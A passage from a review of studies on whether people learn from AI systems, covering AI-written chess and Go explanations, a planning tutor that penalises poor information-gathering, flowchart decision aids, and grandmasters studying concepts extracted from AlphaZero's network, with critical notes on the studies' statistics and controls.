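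Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the tree-based explanations and a human expert's, although a study of this size could miss one. Participants still preferred the expert's explanations. They did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the sample-based ones, even though they predicted much better with the tree-based ones. Some said an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be valid for another. Participants also did not reliably identify false statements.

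These participants had an easier task than those in the circuit trial. Each explanation was about the agent they had just watched, and they could read it while they answered. Someone who had read that the engineer was exploring new rooms only had to work out which way the next one was. In the circuit trial, people had to remember a general method, recognise that it also applied to water pipes, and carry out several steps on a new drawing.

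The tree's questions also cover only the current decision, and this was a problem even for GPT-4. When the rescue-focused agents were about to reach an immediate goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action from these explanations only 40% of the time.

### Following written advice in chess

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, also left the text on the screen. They gave 30 university students 30 chess puzzles each. For ten puzzles the students had no help, for ten they saw the solution from a children's chess book, and for ten they saw an explanation by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They had given o3 a chess engine's best moves, including its answers to up to three possible replies each time the opponent moved.

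The score was the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position. The researchers calculated it once for the opponent's best reply and once for whichever of the opponent's top three replies the player handled worst. They also had o3 solve the puzzles:

| Player and opponent's replies | No text | Book | o3's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, best reply | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
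| Students, worst-handled reply | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3, best reply | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3, worst-handled reply | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Perfect play would score 0.722. Students scored higher with either text than without one, but even against the expected reply, o3's text closed only a little over half of the gap to perfect play. Some students did not follow the right moves even with those moves in front of them.

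The students' scores with the two texts differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, too little to rank the texts when individual students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12. o3 scored higher with its own text in both comparisons, but the students scored higher with o3's text in only one, which is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as a stand-in for human learners. One of o3's explanations also called a black knight a pawn, which could confuse a student looking at the board. Cui and colleagues did not test whether the students could solve similar puzzles later without the text.

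### Strong players that explain themselves

The models in the circuit trial date from early 2025, and those in the search-and-rescue study are older. Much stronger models exist now and would probably make fewer mistakes about how a circuit works. No comparable human trial seems to have tested explanations by a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much better people would learn from them.

Some newer systems both play a game and explain their moves in English. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos to play Go at about professional level. It first learned from positions analysed by the Go program KataGo, mixed with examples of reasoning in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning, regardless of whether its explanation was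 right.

Strong amateur players checked 226 of LoGos's answers. They judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 125 of the explanations. They found 61 explanations ambiguous and 40 wrong. LoGos sometimes misused Go terms or wrote something too general to be useful, such as that a move would establish "strong positional influence". A learner who trusted the explanations because the moves were good would pick up many false reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models which can explain their reasoning in English may help people learn faster, but Ma and colleagues did not test any learners.

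In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a chess network. The resulting system, QUEEN, explains the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combines these explanations into one for the current position, and QUEEN trains on it. Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

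But GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, gave QUEEN's explanations only 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and describing what each move achieves, compared with 3.61 for its own. The judge may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pass on false descriptions from one round of training to the next. They did not ask any chess players to read the explanations.

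## A tutor that corrects how people plan

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor that follows how a learner searches for a good move and corrects the search step by step. The policy it teaches is a rule for what to look at next and when to stop looking. A written explanation can describe a good move, but it doesn't show the teacher how the learner looks for one.

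### Paying to look ahead

The player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. There are three directions to choose from, and each leads through a second location to a fork with two final destinations, which makes six routes. Every location holds a gain or loss in virtual dollars, and the amounts grow with distance:

| Step | Possible rewards, all equally likely |
|---|---|
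| First | −4, −2, 2, 4 |
| Second | −8, −4, 4, 8 |
| Third | −48, −24, 24, 48 |

All the rewards are hidden at first. Before moving, players can click on any location to reveal its reward, for $1 per click. The fee represents the time and effort of thinking ahead. The clicks also give the tutor a record of what each player considered and in what order, which normally can't be observed.

### Planning as a decision problem

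Callaway and colleagues treat planning itself as a decision problem. The state b is what the player knows, and the actions are to click on a hidden location or to stop and move. A click has a reward of −1. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected total on the best route, given what the player knows. A policy for this problem is a planning strategy. The value of an option c is

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c) + max Q(b′, c′)]

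Here r is the option's immediate reward, b′ is what the player knows afterwards, and E is the average over everything the click might reveal. If the player stops, there is no future value to add. The researchers solved the problem by backward induction, which starts with the situations where nothing is left to reveal and works back to the untouched map.

Suppose a player has revealed five of the six final destinations. One shows 24 and the other four show losses. If the player stops now, they can expect $24, because the hidden locations on the way average zero. If they reveal the last destination, there is one chance in four that it shows 48, and otherwise they can still go to the 24. Ignoring the small benefit of being able to break a tie, the click is worth

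1/4 × 48 + 3/4 × 24 − 1 = 29

The loss of an option is the regret from choosing it:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Stopping here has a loss of 29 − 24 = $5. Clicking a location next to the start would lose at most $1, because the player could still reveal the last destination afterwards.

For the whole map, the best strategy is to inspect the final destinations first. As soon as one shows a reward of 48, the player should stop and go there without checking the locations on the way. On 82% of maps, at least one of the six destinations has this reward. If none does, the player should go to the best one, working backwards from the destinations only to break a tie.

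### A delay for every poor step

During practice, the tutor responds to every click and to the decision to stop. A player who makes a mistake has to wait for

delay in seconds = 2 + a × loss

While people wait, the tutor highlights the locations they should have inspected or displays a message that they should have stopped. The researchers chose the constant a so that moving without any planning causes a delay of 42 seconds. According to *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020), the best strategy earns $39.97 per map with these rewards. Moving at random earns nothing on average. The constant therefore has to be about 1. In the example, stopping too early would cause a delay of 7 seconds, and the needless click would cause a delay of at most 3 seconds.

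The delays are a form of reward shaping, which speeds up reinforcement learning in robots by adding rewards or penalties along the way. A robot rewarded only at the end of a long task has trouble finding out which of its actions helped. Callaway and colleagues think people have the same problem, because they also learn to plan partly by trial and error. For example, someone may find a 48 at once by clicking at random, or plan perfectly and have bad luck.

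One comparison group got feedback on its moves instead. If a player set off in the wrong direction, the tutor named the right one and imposed a delay based on the money lost. But it judged the move by all the rewards on the map, including those the player hadn't seen. Suppose a player finds a reward of 48 on the left and stops looking, as the best strategy requires. The left route turns out to be worth 42 in total, but a hidden route on the right is worth 60. On the same scale as before, this player would have to wait 20 seconds despite having planned perfectly. People often get this kind of feedback in real life, when they find out how a decision turned out, but it is a poor way to teach planning, so the group that practised without feedback is the more informative comparison.

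### Five tests of the tutor

In each of the first five experiments, participants practised on ten maps and then took a test without feedback. The score is 0 for choosing routes at random and 100 for the best known strategy:

| Experiment | Test | People | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same task | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| 2 | Harder task | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
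| 3 | Harder task, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| 4 | Task without an obvious structure | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| 5 | Road trip | 710 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, people who received feedback on their planning earned about $7 more per map than people who received none (p = 0.005). The tutor's main effect was that people looked at a final destination first more often. They did so on 97.7% of test maps after feedback on planning, 64.5% after feedback on moves and 66.1% after no feedback. Callaway and colleagues estimate that this habit raised a person's score by 67 points, enough to account for the whole difference between the groups.

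In the second experiment's harder task, participants routed an aeroplane through five airports. Each click cost $3, and the rewards could take any value, but the last step still mattered most. The people who had practised with feedback on planning did better than both other groups. In the third experiment, 248 of the 297 participants returned to take this test at least 24 hours after practice. Dropout rates were similar across the three groups (16% to 18%), so they are unlikely to explain the result. This is a much stronger test of retention than Narayan's small one. The tutor's group also scored no lower after a day than the corresponding group in the second experiment had scored immediately after practice, though these were different people.

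The fourth experiment removed the pattern that makes the best strategy easy to describe. Rewards at every step were −10, −5, 5 or 10, so the final destinations no longer mattered more than the other locations. The best strategy was to follow up on promising routes, prefer locations that several routes share, and stop according to a complicated rule. The tutor still raised scores by 18 points compared with no feedback (p = 0.002). But the people it taught used a strategy resembling the best one only 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% without feedback, so most must have improved in some simpler way.

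The fifth experiment tested far transfer. Participants acted as travel agents and planned cheap road trips by typing the names of cities into a search engine to find hotel prices. Every trip had to end in a city with an airport. Hotels in those cities cost $100, $320, $350 or $380, while hotels elsewhere cost $130 to $145. So it was again best to check the end of the trip first, but participants had to discover this for themselves.

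People who practised with feedback on planning scored 8 points higher than those who practised without feedback (one-sided p = 0.023). They also did better than a fourth group of 253 people, who watched a video about making plans and scored 42.4. But they did not do significantly better than people who received feedback on moves (p = 0.20). Almost everyone in the group given feedback on planning had learned to start from the end in the spider game. Yet on the road trips, that group checked an airport hotel first only 46.3% of the time, compared with 39.4% in each of the other two practice groups.

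Participants had help in making even this modest transfer. Before the test, they all read that the spider game was a metaphor for life, wrote down what they had learned, and described how they could use it to plan a road trip. Callaway and colleagues point out that doing both tasks in one session also made the connection easier to see, and they expect less transfer in real life.

In a follow-up, people kept using the taught strategy in a new environment where it was no longer especially good. They had apparently learned the strategy but not when to use it. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

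### Is it the penalty or the information?

The tutor both makes people wait and shows them what they should have done. The sixth experiment separated the two, with 417 people and the original spider game:

| Feedback during practice | Test score |
|---|---|
| Delay and information | 87.5 |
| Delay only | 77.7 |
| Information only | 71.8 |
| None | 75.8 |

Only the full feedback led to significantly higher scores than no feedback (p = 0.024). Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts of the feedback matter and that the delay is "especially critical". The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second has little support, since the delay alone raised scores by only 2 points (p = 0.74).

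The delay may have helped by giving people time to study the correction, whereas the theory attributes its effect to the unpleasantness of waiting. In the full version, the information stayed on the screen throughout the delay. People who got only the information saw it for one second after a wrong click, which is very little time to compare two sets of locations on a web. The experiment could have tested this explanation by showing the information for just as long but letting people dismiss it at any time.

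### When a look ahead can be wrong

In the spider game, a click reveals the exact reward. Real forecasts are less reliable, and people may want to check them again. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2023) extends the tutor to handle such unreliable information. Each click gives a noisy reading of the reward, and players can click on the same location as often as they like. The program combines the readings into an estimate, weighting each by its reliability. If the initial estimate is 0 and a reading of 20 is equally reliable, the new estimate is 10. A second reading of 20 raises it to 13.3.

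Because players can repeat clicks without limit, the program can no longer work out the value of every possible sequence. Even with exact readings, backward induction is practical only for small maps, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) had already introduced a faster method for larger ones. Heindrich and colleagues' program looks only one click ahead:

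value of a click ≈ chance that it changes the chosen route × expected improvement − cost of the click

If one destination looks far better than the rest, another reading has little value because it is unlikely to change the choice. If two destinations look almost equally good, a second reading of either may be worth taking. The tutor's feedback is also simpler, with the same delay for every wrong click and a longer one for stopping too early.

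The researchers tested this tutor with 330 people, using maps of up to 60 locations. Practice began with a choice between only a few clicks on a map of eight locations, and became harder in stages. At each stage, people with the tutor watched a video of the strategy and then practised with feedback. One control group practised without a tutor, and another had a fake tutor whose videos and feedback were random.

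| Practice | Median test score | Learned to start from the destinations | Clicks that matched the program's choice (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tutor | 22.67 | 71% | 32% |
| With the fake tutor | 14.11 | 43% | 25% |
| Alone | 11.46 | 16% | 12% |

The program's median score on the maps given to the tutor's group was 22.41, so the group did about as well as the program, although they mostly clicked on different locations. They had picked up its general approach, which was apparently enough to earn a similar score. But they rarely learned when to take a second reading. Their repeated clicks agreed with the program's only 18% of the time on average, compared with 8% for people who had practised alone. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback, because the tutor's group also watched videos of the strategy.

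The gains were smaller in a more realistic task. Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, used data from an Iranian financial institution that had to choose between five investment projects. Participants could pay for up to five ratings from six experts, who differed in reliability and could rate each project on six criteria. The program's strategy is to ask one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project on the most important criterion, then ask the other for a second opinion if the rating is the maximum of 5, and otherwise move on to another project.

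Heindrich and Lieder tested 301 people and measured scores in standard deviations above a program that requested ratings at random. People who practised with the tutor scored 0.33, those who practised alone scored −0.02, and the program whose strategy the tutor taught scored 1.17. People trained by the tutor made a correct first request on 56% of test problems, compared with 33% for those who practised alone. The tutored group correctly asked for a second opinion on 11% of problems, compared with 7% for the other group, although many problems may have given people no reason to ask for one.

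### Turning the strategy into a flowchart

The tutor never describes its strategy, so learners have to work it out from many small corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues developed AI-Interpret, a program that writes the strategy down. They recorded the best planning policy's clicks on 64 maps and described each click with yes-or-no features, such as whether the location was among the farthest ones still hidden. AI-Interpret sorts similar clicks into groups and looks for a short logical rule that reproduces them. If no simple rule earns at least about 70% of the original policy's reward, the program drops the group that is hardest to describe and tries again. The resulting rule may leave out some of the policy's unusual choices but still earn nearly as much.

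The researchers then translated the rules into flowcharts by hand. In the flowchart for a game with the same rewards as the spider's web, the user answers whether a location is on the farthest level among those still hidden and whether the last click revealed a 48, which leads to "Click it" or "Don't click it". This rule earns 39.17 points per map, compared with 39.97 for the best policy. The difference is small because the rule leaves out little more than how to break ties.

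Three experiments compared people who used a flowchart with people who had none:

| Where rewards vary most | People | Flowchart's reward, as a share of the best policy's | Median score without flowchart | Median score with flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 157 | 98% | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| First step | 146 | 94% | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Same at every step | 119 | 75% | 4.00 | 6.20 |

The differences in the first and third rows were significant, but the one in the second was not (p = 0.14). When the first step matters most, people tend to look there anyway, so they have little to gain from the advice.

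The flowchart stayed available during the test. Skirzyński and colleagues also told its users to follow it and paid them for doing so, while the other group earned its bonus by scoring points. The results therefore show that people can read and apply the flowcharts, at least approximately, but not whether anyone could plan better once the flowchart was gone. The same problem affects a fourth experiment, in which 214 people with flowcharts in front of them had a median score of 20.10, compared with 14.25 for 226 people who got feedback on their moves. That feedback was also of a kind that can punish good planning.

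A flowchart is also tedious to use, because people have to think of a click before they can check it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) first confirmed this in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, with 42 people who had to follow a fixed clicking procedure. Those with step-by-step instructions made 85% of their clicks correctly and took 21 seconds per problem, while those with a flowchart made 69% correctly and took 32 seconds. The researchers then wrote a program that converts the logical rules into instructions, using a dictionary of phrases for each task.

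They tested these instructions with 109 people on two tasks. In one, people planned road trips much like those in Callaway's experiment. In the other, they chose between three mortgages and could reveal up to three interest rates for different periods. The instructions advised them to look first at the most distant hotels or the longest-term rates. People given this advice chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for those without it. On the road trips, they scored 276 points, compared with 237.

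This time, participants could ignore the advice, and they earned their bonus by making good decisions. But the advice was again on the screen throughout, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that people may have followed it without understanding why it worked. On the road trips, only half of the participants' clicks agreed with the advice.

### A short strategy and visible thinking

The evidence that people perform well unaided and retain what they learned is better for the tutor than for most methods of teaching a machine's policy. But the strategy it taught in its most successful experiments fits into one sentence: "Check the final destinations first and stop when you find a 48." None of these experiments compared the tutor with giving people that sentence before the test. If the sentence worked as well, reading it would be faster than practicing on ten maps with delays. The tutor might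 still be better at making the strategy a habit, or at teaching strategies that are hard to put into words. The best evidence for the latter is the fourth experiment, where even the flowchart for the task earned only 75% of the best policy's reward.

The tutor's other advantage is that it can distinguish a planning mistake from an unlucky choice, because it tracks exactly which rewards a player has seen. The program that sets remedial tests in the delivery game can use only the finished route. The tutor responds to each mistake as it happens, but it doesn't choose the next practice map to suit the learner.

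Making people click for information also changes the task, because they no longer have to imagine what a step would lead to. The revealed rewards stay on the screen, so they don't have to remember what they have already considered either. Two people who click on the same locations may still compare the routes differently in their heads, and the tutor would treat them alike. Callaway and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements, or hiding each reward again after a moment so that people have to click whenever they want to think about it. They also acknowledge that a fixed fee is only a rough measure of mental effort. If imagining a step takes much more effort than the fee represents, the best strategy in the game may be too demanding for someone who has to plan without it.

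## Chess grandmasters studying AlphaZero's ideas

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach chess ideas that nobody had identified yet. In the delivery robot and planning tutor studies, the researchers already knew what their learners were supposed to learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. Four of the world's best grandmasters then studied examples of these ideas.

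### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues divide chess knowledge into what people and AlphaZero both know, what only people know, and what only AlphaZero knows. Earlier research mostly studied the shared knowledge. For example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without any games between people.

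Chess masters have also studied AlphaZero's games by eye, and noticed that it often pushes its rook's pawn to h6, where the pawn restricts a castled king (Press and Golubev, 2026, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*). An idea like this is easy to describe and copy. But people who study games this way rely on concepts they already have, so they may miss ideas that don't fit. Schut and colleagues therefore searched the network itself, without specifying in advance what to look for.

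### A concept as a direction

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position, gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, many moves deep, before AlphaZero chooses a move. The researchers wanted to find the ideas behind whole sequences of moves, so they used both the network and the search.

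Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They write the direction as a vector v, which has one weight for each activation z:

strength of the concept in a position = v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

For a familiar concept, such as control of the centre, a researcher can collect positions that contain it and look for weights that give those positions high sums. Nobody can collect positions for a concept that nobody knows. Instead, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line that it considered in its search but rated as worse. If AlphaZero was pursuing some idea, the idea should be more strongly present in the preferred line:

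minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

so that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of the worse one. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations.

Lee's program derives the same kind of inequality when it compares the delivery robot's route with an alternative. The numbers in the delivery task stand for mud, recharging and steps, but nobody knows what most of AlphaZero's activations stand for.

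A toy network with three activations shows how the search for a direction works. Suppose the preferred line leads to activations of (5, 2, 1) and the worse line to (3, 2, 4). As printed, the conditions would allow all the weights to be zero, so this example requires the preferred line's weighted sum to be at least 1 higher. The smallest weights that achieve this are (0, 0, −1/3), which respond only to the third activation. A second pair of lines has activations of (4, 3, 5) for the preferred line and (2, 2, 4) for the worse one. These weights fail on the second pair because the third activation is higher in its preferred line. The smallest weights that fit both pairs are (1/2, 0, 0), which respond only to the first activation, the one that was higher in both preferred lines. The second pair showed that the third activation was lower in the first preferred line only by coincidence.

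The researchers get more comparisons from one position by also using worse lines that branch off after the first few moves of the preferred one. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also run the calculation with the inequality reversed, because a plan may be meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

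The researchers looked for new concepts in two layers of AlphaZero's network. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so a great many directions can satisfy the same conditions. The researchers used two filters to remove directions that represented ideas people already knew or that fitted only a single position.

### Can another network learn it?

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. For each candidate direction, the program looks for other positions in which the same inequalities hold between AlphaZero's preferred line and a worse one. The researchers use some of these positions, which they call prototypes, for teaching and keep the rest for a test.

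The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, which already plays chess but picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Training changes the student's move probabilities π_s to bring them closer to the teacher's probabilities π_t:

loss = Σ KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)), added up over the teaching positions x

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The test score is the share of unseen prototypes for which the student and teacher give the highest probability to the same move.

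The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes of a concept. AlphaZero had needed a further 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to do as well on the concept's test positions as a student that learned from a small set of prototypes.

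Students trained on a concept's prototypes also did better than the others on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, and part of the students' progress may have little to do with the concept.

### Is it new to people?

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next one compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers put positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied, which mathematicians call the rank:

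| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, so the researchers looked for new concepts there. They argue that more varied positions don't explain the difference, because the boards themselves have almost the same rank. This is not a strong argument, because the rank of the boards is a poor measure of how pieces combine, and AlphaZero may reach unusual combinations without having any new idea about them.

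To score a single concept, the program tries to rebuild its vector v from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error when using k directions from human games) − (error when using k directions from AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between v and the closest vector that the program can build. If the error is 0.30 with human directions and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

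The researchers also restricted the search to positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. A difference in their choices suggests that the right move depends on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

A positive novelty score is some evidence that an idea is rarer in human games, but grandmasters may still know the idea. They may seldom get the chance to use it, or they may reject it because they would have trouble playing the positions that follow.

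### A queen retreat

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the grandmaster chose this move too. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, pulling the queen back to White's first row and beginning to regroup its pieces on the queenside, the other half of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero no other plan keeps White's advantage.

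It is hard to say what a player should learn from this. When the delivery robot drives around mud, the learner has only a few features to consider, and the detour puts a limit on one of them. The lines that start with Qc1 and Rxh5 differ in many ways, so a player who concluded that the queen should retreat when an attack stalls might be wrong in the next position. Schut and colleagues describe the concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

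Two other puzzles do share a concept but look even less alike. In one, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, or nine points of material for six by the usual count. White is better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. White would be losing if Black hadn't moved that pawn.

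In the other puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2, which prepares a later pawn sacrifice on b4, in front of its own king. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common, but suggest that both plans use the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of White's pieces. They also calculated how the concept relates to known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are too general for a player to work out from them when to play Bg5.

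### Four players and their scores

All four participants were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose players of this level because they thought such ideas might lie within their zone of proximal development, just beyond what they could find by themselves. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts, and the experiment had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept.
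2. The player studied the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

The players worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for the solutions. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained a move in words. The researchers withheld this information because chess students often learn from sets of puzzles on a theme, and to avoid giving the players faulty explanations. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers marked even a matching move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

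| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table lists the fourth player's gain as 6%, but the gain calculated from the scores is 9 percentage points. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. On the concept behind Bg5 and Qd2, the score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

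The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a move as useful but "not natural". They also found the puzzles very complicated, and thought one idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. The comments in the 2023 version include an objection to one of AlphaZero's pawn moves (58…g4).

### How strong the evidence is

The players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after studying. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error seems too small. Players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, so with eight improvements, two declines and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. At that minimum, the gain would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but it might not be if the changes varied more. A cruder test that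 counts only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence of a gain, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if improvements and declines were equally likely.

The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved, and without that player the score rose from 33% to 49%. The player with the lowest first score improved the most, and the one with the highest improved the least. Teaching could produce this pattern, since the weakest scorer had the most to learn, but so could luck on the first set of puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, which kept them from unconsciously saving the easy ones for the end. But with only four puzzles per concept in each set, one set could easily be harder than the other by chance.

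Schut and colleagues recognise these limits and call the study a proof of concept. They do less to rule out the possibility that the players learned something much simpler than the concepts. The filters select positions in which AlphaZero's move is likely to surprise people. Suppose a grandmaster narrows a position down to four sensible moves and normally picks the most active one. After seeing a dozen solutions like Qc1 and Qd2, they might start picking the quietest one instead. Their score would rise even if they hadn't learned when such a move is right.

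The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who always look for hidden ideas. But these players presumably looked for them in the first set too, and still found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves.

The paper describes no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The experiment with student networks had a control, in which some networks learned from random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters would have them study AlphaZero's solutions to equally surprising puzzles from other concepts, then take the same final test. If they improved just as much, they would have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. The researchers could have done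 this even with four players, by testing each one on some concepts they had studied and some they hadn't.

The study also had no delayed test and did not examine the players' later games. Solving a puzzle is easier than using the idea in a game, because someone who gets a puzzle knows there is something to find. In a game, the player would have to notice unprompted that it was time to abandon an attack and play Qc1.

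### Agreement with AlphaZero as the goal

Marking moves only as right or wrong has the same weakness in chess as in the delivery task. A grandmaster who picks the second-best move gets the same mark as one who blunders. A strong engine could have estimated how much each answer reduced the player's winning chances, the chess version of regret. It could also have checked AlphaZero's choices, including the disputed pawn move.

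Even a perfect engine's favourite move may not be the best one for a person, who has to find all the moves that follow. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, took this into account. They trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end. Their program then recommends the move with the best expected result if the person plays on in their usual way:

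recommended move = the move a that maximises Q_human(s, a)

The program that chose the kitchen tip instead valued each action as if the trained policy, not the player, would make all later decisions. It could therefore give a high value to a tip that players couldn't follow up, which may help explain why the kitchen tip saved much less time than predicted.

In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, Narayanan and colleagues' recommendations significantly improved the results of players with low and medium skill. For highly skilled players, they worked about as well as an expert engine's moves. Agreement with AlphaZero may therefore be a reasonable goal for grandmasters but a poor one for club players, who could reach a better position without knowing how to play it. The experiment measured how people played with the recommendations, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned from them.

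### Would words have helped?

Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, much as Qian and Unhelkar's learners set up their own situations for the rescue robot. A grandmaster could then play Rxh5 and find out what goes wrong. This might teach more than a fixed solution, which shows AlphaZero's plan but leaves the player to work out why their own plan is worse.

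Naming the concept might add little. In an experiment with 100 online puzzles, Cui and colleagues gave the language model o3 only the names of the chess concepts in each puzzle, such as a fork or king safety. Its average score, an engine's estimate of its winning chances, hardly changed (0.611, compared with 0.622 without help). When they gave it the engine's best moves and the main replies instead, it scored 0.851. A player who knows a concept's name still has to find the move that carries it out. Names may help grandmasters much more than they helped o3, but AlphaZero's new concepts don't have names yet.

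Press and Golubev had language models explain engine moves using patterns that recur across many positions. Fifteen titled players preferred these explanations to simpler ones 59.9% of the time, but nobody tested whether the players learned from them.

### Work since the grandmaster study

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with other players, but *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Using an open-source program matters because AlphaZero's code and games are not public, so outsiders can't rerun the original search for concepts.

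In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used similar sparse vectors to look for six familiar concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The vectors detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% in the deep ones. This fits Schut and colleagues' decision to look for unfamiliar ideas near the end of the network. It could also mean that deep layers store familiar concepts in a form that a single vector can't capture.

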